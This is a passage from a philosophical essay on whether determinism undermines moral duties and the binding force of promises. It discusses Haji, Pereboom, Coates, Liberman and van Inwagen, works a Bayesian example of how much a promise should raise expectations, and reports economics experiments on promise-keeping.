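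Other kinds of reasons seem to work the same way. A starving person who cannot eat may have no reason to try, but if she cannot resist eating, she still has an excellent reason to eat. Similarly, nobody thinks a belief is unjustified merely because the evidence makes it impossible to doubt. Robert Lockie does extend the symmetry claim to belief, and argues that determinists therefore cannot be justified in believing determinism. *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?* replies that such arguments depend on the "able not to" principle, which is much less compelling than "ought" implies "can".

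Haji's argument is more theoretical. He uses an account from Fred Feldman, on which people ought to bring about the best of the possible worlds open to them. The sun rises tomorrow in every world open to Ada, including the best one, so the account seems to imply that she has a duty to make the sun rise. Haji avoids this result by requiring that she be able to prevent anything she has a duty to bring about. Elzein avoids it by limiting duties to outcomes that depend on the agent's intentions. Ada therefore has no duty to make the sun rise, but she still has a duty to keep quiet, because her silence depends on her intentions even if earlier causes determined them.

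Haji could try to answer the example of the child by adopting a narrower meaning of "can". Vranas counts a person as able to do something if she has the skills, physical capacities and knowledge, even if she could never bring herself to do it. In that sense Elzein can harm the child, so her duty not to is no counterexample. But Ada was also able to keep quiet at the party in that sense, and it is much less clear that determinism takes such an ability away, so the narrower meaning would protect the symmetry claim but weaken line 4.

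Pereboom gives a gentler example in his review of an earlier book by Haji, *Reason's Debt to Freedom*. It would be odd to deny that you ought to feed your child just because you couldn't help doing it. He adds that telling someone she ought not to do what she cannot avoid seems unfair, but telling her she ought to do what she cannot help doing does not. When he put the question to a class of 70 undergraduates, most sided with Haji. One class is weak evidence, but it suggests that neither side should call its view obvious. Elzein's argument about reasons is more persuasive than the examples, because it explains why being unable to comply should matter when being unable to disobey does not.

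### A world without broken duties

Even if Elzein is right, a hard determinist who reads "can" in the strong sense must accept that nobody ever fails to do their duty. Elzein argues that this makes surprisingly little difference to someone deciding what to do. In her main example, a woman is alone with her uncle when he collapses. He was about to change his will in favour of his two small children, who have just lost their mother. If she walks away without calling an ambulance, she will inherit everything and can buy a Ferrari. She believes she has a duty to call only if she does call.

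The niece can still see that calling would be better, on virtually any moral theory. Duties rest on such facts and add no separate weight. She also does not know in advance that she cannot call, so she can deliberate as sensibly as the person weighing up two jobs. Elzein borrows a starker comparison from John Martin Fischer, in which someone must choose between two doors, with a million dollars behind one and a den of rattlesnakes behind the other. It would be ludicrous to think determinism weakens the case for choosing the money.

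However, the niece could escape the duty by walking away, since doing so would show that she never had it. Elzein answers with the example of a blood donor who believes she ought to give blood whenever she is eligible. The donor has an appointment next month, but realises that a holiday in one of the places she is considering would make her ineligible for at least a year. If she cares about the patients, she is very unlikely to choose that holiday in order to lose the duty, and may even see losing it as a reason not to go. Similarly, a niece who cares about her uncle has as much reason to take on the duty as to fulfil it.

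Vilhauer is less confident that motivation would survive. His example is Doug, a hard determinist tempted to steal a car. Doug doesn't know whether he is able to refrain, so he can't be sure that he ought to, and Vilhauer thinks this doubt would weaken his resolve. If Doug steals the car, he will conclude that he had no duty to leave it alone, which gives him less reason to change. Vilhauer presents this as a claim about human psychology. It may be true of people who are moved mainly by the thought of duty, but Elzein's donor is not such a person.

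Vilhauer's solution is to base moral reasons on desires. If Doug wants to act virtuously and believes that stealing is incompatible with this, he has a reason not to steal. People can want things they can't get, so he has this reason even if he is causally determined to take the car. If he also wants to steal but, on reflection, wants his desire to act virtuously to be the one that moves him, Vilhauer says he has most reason to walk away, even if the desire to steal turns out to be stronger.

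This works for Ada, who wants to be a good friend. But it gives no reason to a gossip who doesn't want to be virtuous, and the gossip is the person Ben would most like to have a reason.

Pereboom's solution, which does not depend on what the gossip wants, distinguishes the "ought" of duty, which demands a particular action from a particular person, from an evaluative "ought". When we say that Larry, after a run of undeserved misfortunes, ought to win the lottery, we mean that it would be good if he won, not that he has a duty to win. Pereboom thinks that people can also use this evaluative "ought" to recommend actions, provided that, as far as the speaker knows, the other person might act on the recommendation. Ben can therefore tell Ada in January that she ought to keep his secret. If she tells it in September, his advice was still appropriate when he gave it.

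Pereboom distinguishes recommendations from duties, and the difference matters most after someone has acted. After the party, Ben wants to say more than that silence would have been better. Elzein's defence is about future decisions, and she admits that it seems paradoxical to say nobody ever violates a duty. If Ada violated no duty, her apology begins to sound like regret over an accident. By the same reasoning, a government that had locked up harmless people would have violated no duty.

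Pereboom questions line 2 of Haji's argument to try to leave people something to protest about. He thinks some kinds of wrongness don't depend on duty. Tax evasion would still be legally wrong in a deterministic world, and a psychopathic killer's murders would plausibly be wrong in some sense even if he could not have refrained and so had no duty to refrain. Ben could then protest that what Ada did was callous. That may be enough for protest, but he still could not truthfully tell her that she ought, in the sense he wanted, to have kept quiet.

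### When a conclusion counts against its premises

Pereboom has also argued that Haji's conclusion is evidence against his premises. The conclusion implies that nothing Hitler did was wrong if determinism is true. Much of the support for principles such as "ought" implies "can" is that they seem right, so a conclusion that seems so badly wrong should make us less confident in them.

Sommers (2009) argues in *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism* that this reply also applies to Pereboom's own view, which implies that Hitler deserved no blame. That conclusion is just as hard to accept. It depends on the principle that people don't deserve blame for acts that trace back to factors beyond their control, which Pereboom supports by appealing to our intuitions about Plum. If an incredible conclusion counts against Haji's premises, it should count against Pereboom's too.

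Sommers is himself a sceptic about blame, and expects Pereboom's principle to survive once we have weighed everything. But he thinks we still have to do the weighing, and suggests asking which belief is harder to give up, which fits better with our other well-supported beliefs, which we can more easily explain away, and which is more useful.

Ada, who rejects desert and keeps duty, needs a reason to reject desert that doesn't count equally against duty. Evolutionary explanations may not provide one, because they may explain away both beliefs. Anger at wrongdoers would have helped our ancestors to deter them whether or not anyone deserved it, and a feeling of being bound by duties would have helped them to cooperate. She has a better argument from coherence, since Pereboom and Caruso can describe a recognisable moral life without desert, but even their account relies on claims about what people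 may and may not do to one another.

### The "can" in "ought" implies "can"

Haji's argument depends most on line 4. The symmetry claim settles whether determinism would abolish all duties or only broken ones, but neither result follows unless determinism takes away the ability that duty requires. Line 4 is true if "can" has its strong sense. But if duty requires only the weak ability, which Ada had at the party, she had a duty to keep quiet and broke it, even if determinism is true. Haji calls this the most promising compatibilist reply.

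Haji answers it in his 2023 book, *Obligation and Responsibility*, by distinguishing general abilities from specific ones. A cyclist who is asleep and has no bicycle still has the general ability to ride. Her ability becomes more specific as she gains the opportunity to ride and as her physical and mental state allows it. Haji argues that the weak "can" might refer to an ability anywhere on this scale, and he sees no principled way to keep it from meaning a merely general ability, which is not enough for duty. He adds that compatibilists cannot simply assume that duty requires a specific ability, since any argument for this would probably presuppose the weak "can".

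Pereboom is not a compatibilist, but he thinks compatibilists have a good answer. Suppose you have promised to collect a friend from the airport. If you are too drunk to drive, or your car has broken down, you have no duty to collect her, although you still have the general ability to drive there. Libertarians and compatibilists can agree that duty requires a more specific ability, even if they disagree about whether the past and the laws of nature must be held fixed.

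He then gives an example of an ability that is weak and specific. Mario, a native Italian speaker who is fluent in English, is having dinner with Pereboom at an Italian restaurant in New York. The menus are in both languages and the waiter is from Italy, but Mario orders in English. "You could have ordered in Italian!" Pereboom tells him. This seems true, but if determinism is true and we hold the past and the laws fixed, it is false. So we must be allowing the past to vary a little while holding fixed the menu, the waiter and Mario's Italian.

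Mario had no duty to order in Italian, so the example shows only that we often use "can" in this way. The airport case comes closer to involving a duty. A third driver might be sober, have a working car, and stay at home to watch football. If determinism is true, he is, in the strong sense, as unable to go as the other two. Yet almost everyone would excuse the other two but not him, and few would change their minds on hearing that his laziness had causes. A libertarian can reply that we judge him this way only because we assume he could have gone in the strong sense. Haji expects the two sides to reach the same stalemate here as they have over responsibility.

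The purpose of duties favours the weak "can". Pereboom, following Dana Nelkin, says that an "ought" of duty directs a person to do something at a particular time. Telling the drunk driver to go to the airport is useless, because he could not drive there safely however much he wanted to. Telling the football fan to go makes sense, because he would go if he cared a little more about his friend, and being told might make him care more.

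This also helps with the gossip. Fear would stop the woman with a phobia of water even if she cared deeply about the drowning child, and Haji's stricter account of ability excuses her. The gossip lacks only the wish to keep quiet. If caring about Ben would be enough to make her keep quiet, she is more like the football fan, and Ben can say that she ought to do so now.

Vilhauer warns hard determinists against this solution. If Ada accepts that a weak "can" is enough for duty, she will have to explain why it isn't enough for blame, and he thinks that using two senses of "can" makes her theory needlessly complicated. But she has a reason to use two, because duties are meant to guide action, which requires only that people can respond to them. Basic desert is supposed to justify suffering that does no good, so it could plausibly require more control. A compatibilist who thinks the weak ability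 is enough for both will ask exactly what further control blame requires, and Ada will need an argument like Pereboom's four cases or Galen Strawson's regress.

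## Whether a determined agent can bind itself by a promise

Ada would have had some duty to keep quiet even without her promise, because telling would hurt Ben. To see what the promise adds, suppose Ben's secret is only that he is learning the accordion. Telling would then hurt nobody, and Ada could have mentioned it if she had not promised. But she did promise, so most people would say she owes Ben her silence.

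The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes such a duty as peculiar because Ada owes it only to Ben, she didn't have to take it on, and she seems to have created it simply by an act of will. David Hume found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation, in which a priest's words are supposed to turn bread into the body of Christ. Spinoza and Godwin doubted the force of promises for reasons that had little to do with free will. According to a more recent argument, promises cannot bind anyone if nobody has free will.

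### Void promises and good excuses

Ada's promise would not bind her if she made it because Ben was holding a knife to her throat or because a drug was making her agree to everything, or if she was four years old at the time. Hardly anyone would blame her for breaking a window under the same conditions either. Coates (2018), in *Hard incompatibilism and the participant attitude*, builds an argument on this similarity.

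1. Duress, drugs and childhood can prevent a promise from binding.
2. They also excuse people from blame.
3. The best explanation is that binding promises and blame both require free will.
4. Nobody has free will. (Hard determinists and hard incompatibilists agree on this.)
5. So no promise binds anyone.

Coates wants to show how much of ordinary life people would have to revise if they accepted line 4. He does not conclude that promises are worthless.

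The natural reply is that a lack of reasons-responsiveness explains these cases better than line 3 does. A four-year-old hardly understands what a year is, and the drug would have made Ada agree to anything Ben asked. Determinism leaves reasons-responsiveness intact, so if its absence is why their promises fail, a sober adult can bind herself even if she lacks the free will that basic desert requires.

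The reply works better for drugs and childhood than for duress. Someone with a knife at her throat responds to reasons very well, which is why the threat works. Her promise seems to fail because Ben got it by threatening her, and he would gain from the threat if he could hold her to it. This explanation doesn't depend on determinism either, but it means the reply needs two explanations where Coates needs one.

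The untidier account has some independent support, because what voids a promise does not always excuse a harm. A man who gets drunk and drives into his neighbour's wall is to blame for the damage, but if he promised the neighbour his house when equally drunk, few people would hold him to the promise.

Line 3 may also sound more obvious than it is because people say that a promise counts only if someone makes it "of her own free will". Van Inwagen points out that this phrase ordinarily means only that nobody coerced her. Sally signed a contract of her own free will if nobody threatened her with bad consequences for refusing. Someone can say this about Sally without having a view on whether the distant past determined her signature.

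### What a promise can cost

Coates answers that promises can burden people much more than resentment does, so they should require at least as robust a kind of agency. Suppose Ada promises a dying friend that she will bring up his three children. Keeping her word might take fifteen years and most of her savings, whereas if Ben resents her, she might only have a few unpleasant dinners with him. If Ada needs free will before Ben can fairly resent her, it seems odd that she could commit herself to fifteen years of work without it.

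But the size of the burden cannot be what matters. A promise to return a pen is a lighter burden than most resentment, and it would be strange if a determined person could bind herself to return a pen but not to bring up children. Morality can also demand a great deal from people who have promised nothing. Coates accepts this in a note, and agrees that such demands are consistent with hard incompatibilism. He says promissory obligations differ because they arise only because the agent has exercised her agency in a particular way.

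Some other duties that arise from what people do seem to require very little of the agent. If Ada opens a window at a friend's house and the wind knocks over a vase, she may well owe him a new one even though nobody blames her. Unlike a promiser, Ada did not choose to take on her duty, and Coates could point to that difference. But it is not clear why choosing a burden should require a stronger kind of freedom than incurring one by accident. If anything, a burden is easier to justify when the person understood it and agreed to it.

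How much control is required depends more on what justifies a burden than on how heavy the burden is. Basic desert has to justify suffering that helps nobody, whereas Ada's fifteen years of work would greatly benefit three children, and her friend may have relied on what she said and made no other arrangements. So desert can reasonably require more control than promising does, even when keeping the promise is a much heavier burden.

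Coates also uses the second of Pereboom's four cases, in which neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life. Suppose they program him to be obliging, and he promises to feed a neighbour's cat. If the programming prevents his promise from binding him, Pereboom's own reasoning suggests that ordinary causes would prevent anyone's promise from binding them. Coates adds that if a hard incompatibilist finds a relevant difference between Plum and the rest of us, compatibilists could probably use it against Pereboom's original argument.

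There is a good case that Plum's promise to feed his neighbour's cat binds him even though his actions are determined. He understood what he was saying, he could respond to reasons, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, is relying on him. Many people who would excuse Plum for a murder because his actions were determined would still expect him to feed the cat. A hard incompatibilist can accept that the promise binds him and still deny that he would deserve to suffer for breaking it.

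Coates thinks this position has an unwelcome consequence. Anyone who says that promises can bind people who are not morally responsible for making them must say something similar about consent and about paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. Ada's consent to an operation would have to count, and her friends would have to let her spend her savings on a hopeless business, even though she is not responsible for either choice. It is not obvious that a hard determinist should find this unwelcome. A surgeon needs Ada's consent because it is her body and she understands the risks, and determinism changes neither fact.

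A more cautious hard incompatibilist could give up promissory obligation and keep something close to it. When we use "ought" in Pereboom's evaluative sense, we recommend an act as good without demanding it. Coates considers whether a promise might likewise make it good, but not obligatory, for Ada to keep silent. He allows that this might be close enough to the ordinary power to promise. But he asks whether people's actions might then also make blame good or appropriate without making it deserved. If so, hard incompatibilism would differ very little from some kinds of compatibilism.

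Pereboom could accept this, since he already defends blame as protest, but the disagreement about basic desert would remain. The cautious view has a different drawback, since it weakens what Ben receives. He wanted Ada to owe him her silence, and many things that would be good for her to do are not things she owes anybody.

### What the theories of promising require

Whether a promiser needs free will depends partly on why promises bind. Philosophers have several theories about this, and most include little about free will.

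On normative power theories, people can create duties directly by communicating that they intend to do so. H. L. A. Hart thought that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority over one of the promiser's choices. According to Joseph Raz, we have the power to promise because it is valuable to us, giving us more control over our lives and helping us cooperate. David Owens thinks that people often want the authority for its own sake. For example, Ben may want the right to decide whether anyone hears about the accordion, apart from wanting to know what Ada will do. Seana Shiffrin bases the power on our need to form relationships on equal terms.

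People in a deterministic world would have all these interests. A libertarian might object that Raz's "control" is an illusion if earlier causes settled what Ada would promise. But for promises to be useful, Ada only needs enough control to say what she will do and then do it because she said so.

Conventionalist theories explain promises by a shared practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares promising on this view to hitting a home run, which nobody could do without the rules of baseball. John Rawls held that a person who uses a just practice of promising must keep her promises, because otherwise she takes unfair advantage of everyone who follows the rules. He said a promise must be voluntary and deliberate, but did not work out the conditions in detail.

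Suppose a society is choosing which conditions excuse a broken promise. It could excuse anyone who was unable to keep her promise in the strong sense of "can". If determinism is true, this rule would excuse everyone who ever broke a promise, and promises would be useless to the people who rely on them. The society would do better to excuse people who were ill, deceived or trapped in a lift instead.

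T. M. Scanlon's theory is based on expectations. It holds roughly that Ada must keep silent if she has intentionally led Ben to expect her silence, she knows he wants to be assured of it, she has good reason to believe she has assured him, and they both know all this. Ben can release her, and a special justification can excuse her. Ada can meet these conditions even if determinism is true, because they concern only what she and Ben intend and know.

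Her *belief* in determinism could cause trouble, though. Suppose Ben decides that a hard determinist's word means nothing, and Ada can see that he does not believe her. She then has no good reason to think she has assured him, so on Scanlon's theory she may have no promissory obligation. This seems wrong, because Ben's low opinion of determinists should not release Ada from her word. Scanlon's critics raise the same problem about a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more, since most people think he still has to keep the next one.

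Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment. Two people each openly express readiness to commit them both to a plan in which one of them does a certain thing, and the commitment exists once each knows the other has expressed this readiness. They can do this whatever caused them to be ready.

Another theory suits a hard determinist particularly well. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that a promise expresses a resolution, an intention that is especially resistant to revision. An ordinary intention is not enough. A friend who says, "I promise to come to your concert, but I may change my mind if I get a better offer", has not really promised.

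1. To promise something is to express a resolution to do it, on condition that the other person accepts.
2. Such a resolution commits the person who forms it, rationally and morally, unless she has a good excuse.
3. Publicly expressing a state of mind commits people to whatever that state would commit them to, even if they are not really in it.

So a promise commits Ada even if she is lying about her resolution. Liberman adds that Ada must understand that she is making a promise. Someone might tell a personal trainer that she has resolved to train five days a week if the trainer will work with her. If the trainer agrees but neither takes this to be a promise, it isn't one.

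Normative power theorists usually think that a sincere promiser intends to create an obligation. Liberman disagrees, and presumes that even someone who believes there are no obligations can promise sincerely. On this view, a hard determinist whom Haji has persuaded that determinism rules out obligations could still sincerely promise to keep Ben's secret, because she could resolve to keep it and tell him so.

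The theory doesn't refute Haji, because its second premise already says that resolutions can create moral obligations. That premise also needs more support, because someone who resolves to try Thai food and then orders her usual pizza for no good reason has let herself down but wronged no one. Liberman thinks the promisee's acceptance turns this rational commitment into a moral one, and the theory depends heavily on that step. Still, the theory doesn't require the resolution to be uncaused.

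### Believing that one can keep it

Under all of these theories, Ada cannot promise something she thinks she can't do. Van Inwagen said that a man with a 0.43 chance of telling was in no position to promise silence. By his test, a promise is defective if the person making it does not believe she can keep it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the link between ability and defective promises comes up in several essays in his *Thinking about Free Will*.

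Ada can pass the test even though she thinks that nobody is ever able to do otherwise, because the test concerns only whether she believes that she can keep silent. If she believes that she *will* intentionally keep silent, she must believe that she can, since people never do what they are unable to do. This is true even in the strong sense of "can", because if the past and the laws of nature lead to her silence, they allow it. Ada has to deny only that she could also break her promise in the strong sense, and the test allows her to deny that.

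Ada's position is less comfortable if she doubts that she will keep silent. A libertarian can be certain that she is able to keep silent without being certain that she will. But a determinist who uses the strong sense of "able" must be equally confident of both, so if Ada gives a probability of 0.9 to keeping silent, she must give the same probability to being able to. She can be more confident that she is able in the weak sense, because she has kept secrets before, knows what silence involves, and expects nobody to force her to speak.

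So it matters which sense of "able" the test uses. In van Inwagen's example, the pianist Grigory Sokolov has only a general ability to play a certain Chopin prelude when there is no piano nearby, but is able in a stronger sense when he has one. His promise to play would be defective unless he believed he was able to play in both senses. Van Inwagen therefore says that free will concerns the *strongest* sense of "able" that passes the test. One sense is stronger than another if having the first ability guarantees having the second, but not vice versa.

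Kittle objects that there may be no strongest sense of "able". In one example, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Being able to do it with one kind of music does not guarantee being able to do it with the other, so neither sense is stronger. Being able to do it with both kinds playing at once is not a stronger sense either, because someone who can concentrate through both might be unable to concentrate with either alone. Kittle explains this by saying that "able" usually means able in view of certain facts, and different speakers have different facts in mind.

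Van Inwagen could reply that if Mary promises to memorise a pack this evening, when she will have her heavy metal, her promise is not defective just because she could not do it while listening to Mozart. So perhaps the classical sense never passed the first part of the test. But this reply makes the test depend on the circumstances in which the promiser expects to act, which is close to Kittle's explanation. Ada has promised to keep quiet for a year that will include parties, wine and curious friends, so her promise would be defective if she thought she could keep quiet only when alone. It is much less clear that she also needs a belief about what she could do with the position of every atom held fixed.

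Broken promises give a further reason to prefer the weak sense of "able". Van Inwagen imagines that Henry has promised to feed his cat, but goes to stay with the President at Camp David, and the cat starves. He argues that the cat's death is Henry's fault only if Henry was able to feed it. If determinism is true and "able" has its strong sense, Henry's promise would have given him a duty to feed the cat only if he had in fact fed it.

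### Deliberating as a determinist

Promising also seems to involve deliberation. Thomas Aquinas thought that a vow, which he regarded as a promise to God, requires deliberation and a purpose as well as the promise itself. If Ada cannot rationally deliberate while believing in determinism, she may be unable to make the kind of decision a promise expresses.

Van Inwagen held that nobody can deliberate about doing something unless she believes that it is possible for her to do it. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* calls this the best-known claim of its kind. The dispute is over what "possible" means here. If it has the strong sense, Ada seems to contradict herself whenever she deliberates, because she treats two actions as possible while believing that only one is.

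Dennett and Kapitan hold that an agent can deliberate as long as she doesn't know which action she will take, but an example from van Inwagen shows that this ignorance is not enough. If you are in a room with two doors and know that one of them is locked but not which, you can deliberate about which door to *try*, but you can't sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by.

Pereboom's 2014 book offers a fuller account, and Caruso (2014) describes that account as consistent with believing that earlier causes determine one's actions. On this account, the person must not already be certain what she will do. She must also believe that her deliberation will make a difference, so that if she judged one of the actions best, she would normally do it for that reason. The person in the room doesn't believe this, because she thinks that one of the doors would stay shut however good her reasons for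 choosing it. Ada, wondering whether to make Ben a promise, does believe that she would promise or refuse depending on which she judged best.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) argues that Pereboom still has no explanation of why deliberating is irrational in one kind of scenario and appropriate in another. Cohen (2020), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, offers a counterexample to Pereboom's account in which a person believes that whatever she does will result from deterministic manipulation. Cohen also gives four cases, modelled on Pereboom's cases about Plum, that are meant to show that ordinary determinism is no better than manipulation.

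*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* gives the hard-line reply that even a manipulated person can deliberate rationally. This is more plausible for some manipulators than for others. If the manipulator will make Ada promise regardless of what she judges best, her deliberation is as useless as choosing between the two doors. If he instead influences which reasons seem good to her, she still has to weigh those reasons before she can act on them. Ordinary determinism is more like the second case, since the past does not usually produce people's decisions by overruling their judgment.

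Ada's beliefs do change once she has decided. If she is certain that she will keep Ben's secret, she must think it impossible, in the strong sense, that she will tell, so on Pereboom's account she can no longer deliberate about telling. This is no objection to her promise, because a person who makes a resolution is supposed to stop asking whether to act on it. Ben would be alarmed if she were still deciding.

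### Promises to the person who determined them

So far it has not mattered what determined Ada to promise, but Pruss suggests in a blog post that a promise may be void if its recipient determined the promiser to make it. His main target is theistic determinism, the view that God determines everything.

1. If theistic determinism is true, God entirely determines our characters, histories and choices.
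2. If the person who receives a promise entirely determined the promiser's character, history and choice to promise, the promise is invalid.
3. People validly promise something only if they choose to promise it.
4. So if theistic determinism is true, no promise to God is valid.
5. Some promises to God are valid.
6. So theistic determinism is false.

One reader asked why a theistic determinist would accept the second line, which looks like a special case of the claim that determined people are not responsible. A reply below the post says that a valid promise requires more than responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for what they do at gunpoint, but promises they make at gunpoint are invalid.

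The second line is plausible in a human case too. Suppose that Ben is a neuroscientist who has controlled Ada's development since birth so that she would one day promise him her savings. Few people would think he could hold her to it. Suppose instead that he designed her to make a promise to Carol, who knows nothing about this and has cancelled plans because of the promise. That promise seems much more likely to bind. If so, the first promise fails because Ben arranged it for his own benefit, much as he would have done with the knife. Ordinary determinism gives Ada no similar complaint, because being determined by the distant past doesn't mean that anyone arranged her promise for their own benefit.

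Pruss thinks the second line of argument might also support incompatibilism in general. If a free choice can have its ultimate cause outside the person who makes it, then a free promise could have its ultimate cause in the person who receives it. He adds the premise that a free promise to do something permissible is always valid. The promise would then be both valid and invalid, so free choices cannot have their ultimate causes outside the person who makes them.

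A compatibilist can reject the added premise. Suppose Ben falsely tells Ada that he will lose his job if anyone hears about the accordion, and she promises to say nothing. When she discovers the lie, she could reasonably say that the promise no longer binds her, although she made it freely. Similarly, a promise to the person who determined it might be free and still be void because of what that person did.

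Real cases are less extreme than Pruss's. A mother who has brought up her son to be obliging may ask him to promise to call every Sunday. She did much to form his character and she benefits from the promise, yet most people would think he ought to call. Pruss's second line applies only when the person who receives the promise determined everything about it, and it is hard to say how much less would be enough.

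## How much a stated commitment should change our expectations

The obliging son's mother may wonder whether he will call every Sunday, even if he ought to. Likewise, if Ben accepts that Ada's promise binds her, he still has to decide how much more confident it should make him that she will keep his secret.

Ada's promise to keep a secret can be a sign of what she will do later or a cause of it. If people who mean to keep a secret are more willing to promise than people who don't, her promise is a sign that she was already disposed to keep it. The promise can also cause her to stay silent by giving her a motive she would otherwise have lacked. Most promises probably work in both ways, which makes it easy to mistake one effect for the other.

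### The promise as a sign

Ada is a keeper if she would keep the secret all year even without promising, and a breaker if she would not. Before she says anything, Ben puts the probability that she is a keeper at 0.6. He thinks a keeper would agree to promise with probability 0.9, since a few careful people dislike promising anything, and a breaker with probability 0.5, since half of them would feel uneasy and change the subject. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives his new probability that she is a keeper.

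1. The probability that Ada is a keeper and promises is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
2. The probability that she is a breaker and promises is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
3. So the probability that she promises at all is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74.
4. Once she has promised, the probability that she is a keeper is 0.54 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.73.

The gain is modest for a solemn promise because half of the breakers would have promised too. If breakers promised just as often as keepers, the second line would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and Ben's credence would stay at 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.6. The solemnity of the promise matters only if it makes breakers less willing to make it.

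Ben would have learned more from a refusal. Keepers refuse with probability 0.1 and breakers with probability 0.5, so his credence would have fallen to 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.23. Similarly, we usually learn more when someone leaves out a routine remark than when they make it. A host who says he is glad to see you has told you very little, because hosts say it as a matter of course.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. The 0.9 and the 0.5 are estimates of how often two sorts of people make promises. Ben could have reached them by watching his friends, and they would be the same if earlier causes had fixed every one of those promises. If determinism is true, the real probability of Ada's silence may already be either 0 or 1, but Ben doesn't know which, so he can still learn something from her promise. A doctor learns from a test in the same way, even though the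 patient already either has the disease or doesn't.

The estimates are much more open to doubt. If Ben thought breakers had a 0.7 probability of promising, his credence would rise only to about 0.66.

### The promise as a cause

So far the promise has only been evidence of what Ada would have done anyway. But if a quarter of the breakers who promise then keep quiet because they promised, Ben's credence that Ada will keep quiet rises to 0.73 plus a quarter of the remaining 0.27, or about 0.80. If breakers promise just as often as keepers, a promise is no evidence about the person who makes it, but it can still be worth having, because it raises Ben's credence from 0.6 to 0.7.

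Liberman observes in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* that promising usually makes an act more likely, since people are generally motivated to keep their promises. A runner who would give up near the end of a marathon might finish because she has promised her running partner. David Owens calls this a "prophylactic promise". Liberman thinks that if the promise had no such effect, it would be disrespectful to promise to finish while believing there was a significant chance of giving up. But a person can promise in good faith despite doubts about outside events. Ben's credence has to allow for doubts about both Ada's resolve and outside events, because his secret becomes public whether she gossips or her diary is stolen.

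The promise works as a cause only if what Ada says in January affects what she does in September. Determinists can easily accept this, since they think the promise is one of the causes of Ada's conduct. Libertarians can accept it too, provided that the promise makes her silence more likely without guaranteeing it. Promises would be useless only if what people think and say had no dependable connection with what they later do.

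Friedrich Nietzsche made this regularity a condition of promising. In the *Second Essay* of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he describes nature's task with human beings as breeding an animal that can promise. He thought forgetting was healthy and as necessary as digestion. To promise, people had to acquire an opposing power, a "memory of the will", which carries a decision through whatever happens between "I will" and the deed. They also had to learn to think about causes, anticipate the distant future and, above all, become "calculable", even to themselves, because someone who could not predict her own conduct could not vouch for it.

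According to Nietzsche, custom and cruel punishments made people predictable over the course of prehistory. His history is largely guesswork, but the condition itself is plausible. He called the end product of this process the "sovereign individual", who promises slowly and rarely and keeps his word even in the "teeth of fate". Nietzsche called this man free because he had mastered himself, not because his choices were undetermined. He also thought that people punished one another for most of human history before anyone argued that a wrongdoer deserves punishment because he could have acted otherwise. If he was right, people were making and enforcing promises long before they had the idea of desert that Ada rejects.

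### Promises in the laboratory

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether promises change what people do when nobody can enforce them. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as A and B. If A opted out, each got $5. If A opted in, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 regardless of the result and gave A $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case A got nothing. An A who ended up with nothing therefore could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1. In some sessions, B could first send A a non-binding message.

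Without messages, 20 of 45 B's chose to roll, or 44 percent. With messages from B, 28 of 42 did, or 67 percent. In another version, A and B each got $7 if A opted out, and messages raised the share of B's who rolled from 25 to 49 percent. Messages from A to B did not help.

Among the B's who could write to A, 38 of the 48 who promised to roll did (79 percent), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33 percent). We can't attribute this whole gap to promising, because the B's chose whether to promise, and the more generous ones may have been more willing to. In the $7 version, only 4 of the 25 B's who made no promise rolled, a lower rate than when nobody could send a message. This suggests the lack of a promise was a bad sign there, though the numbers are small.

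The comparison between sessions is better evidence that messages change conduct. The share of B's who rolled rose by more than 20 percentage points in both versions. If promises were only signs of generosity, they would help the A's pick out the generous B's without making more B's generous.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the rise by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel guilty when they believe they are giving others less than those others expect. Rolling costs B $4 and gives A a five in six chance of $12, which is worth $10 on average. If B thinks A puts the probability of rolling at *t*, she believes A expects 10 × *t* dollars and will be disappointed by that amount if she takes the money. Let *g* be B's sensitivity to guilt, the number of dollars she would give up to spare A one dollar of disappointment. She will roll if 10 × *g* × *t* is more than 4. Suppose *g* is 0.6. If B thinks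 A puts the probability at 0.5, the guilt from taking the money would be as bad for her as losing $3, so she takes it. If a promise has raised that probability to 0.8, the guilt would be as bad as losing $4.80, so she rolls.

People might also keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations with a similar game for 192 students in Jena, Germany. The students exchanged short messages in pairs before they knew which of them would make the choice. Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the partners did not know whether a switch had happened. A partner who had received a promise therefore had equal reason to expect a roll whether or not the chooser had been switched,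 but only a chooser who had kept the same partner could break her own promise to that person.

| | Same partner | New partner, who had a promise from someone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooser had promised to roll | 73% rolled | 54% rolled |
| Chooser had not promised | 52% rolled | 54% rolled |

Choosers who had promised thought their partners expected about as much in both cases, so expectations cannot explain the fall from 73 to 54 percent. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their own promises in itself.

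His figures also suggest that a promise was hardly a sign of generosity in this game. With a new partner, students who had promised rolled no more often than students who hadn't. This may be because about four in five of the students' messages contained a promise, which is close to the case where breakers promise as often as keepers. Yet students still rolled about 20 percentage points more often when they had made a promise to the partner they were playing with, and the promise seems to have caused the increase.

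Guilt about disappointing a partner's expectations may still play some part. Even after accounting for promises, choosers were more likely to roll if they thought their partner expected it. But Vanberg points out that generous people may assume that others expect them to be generous.

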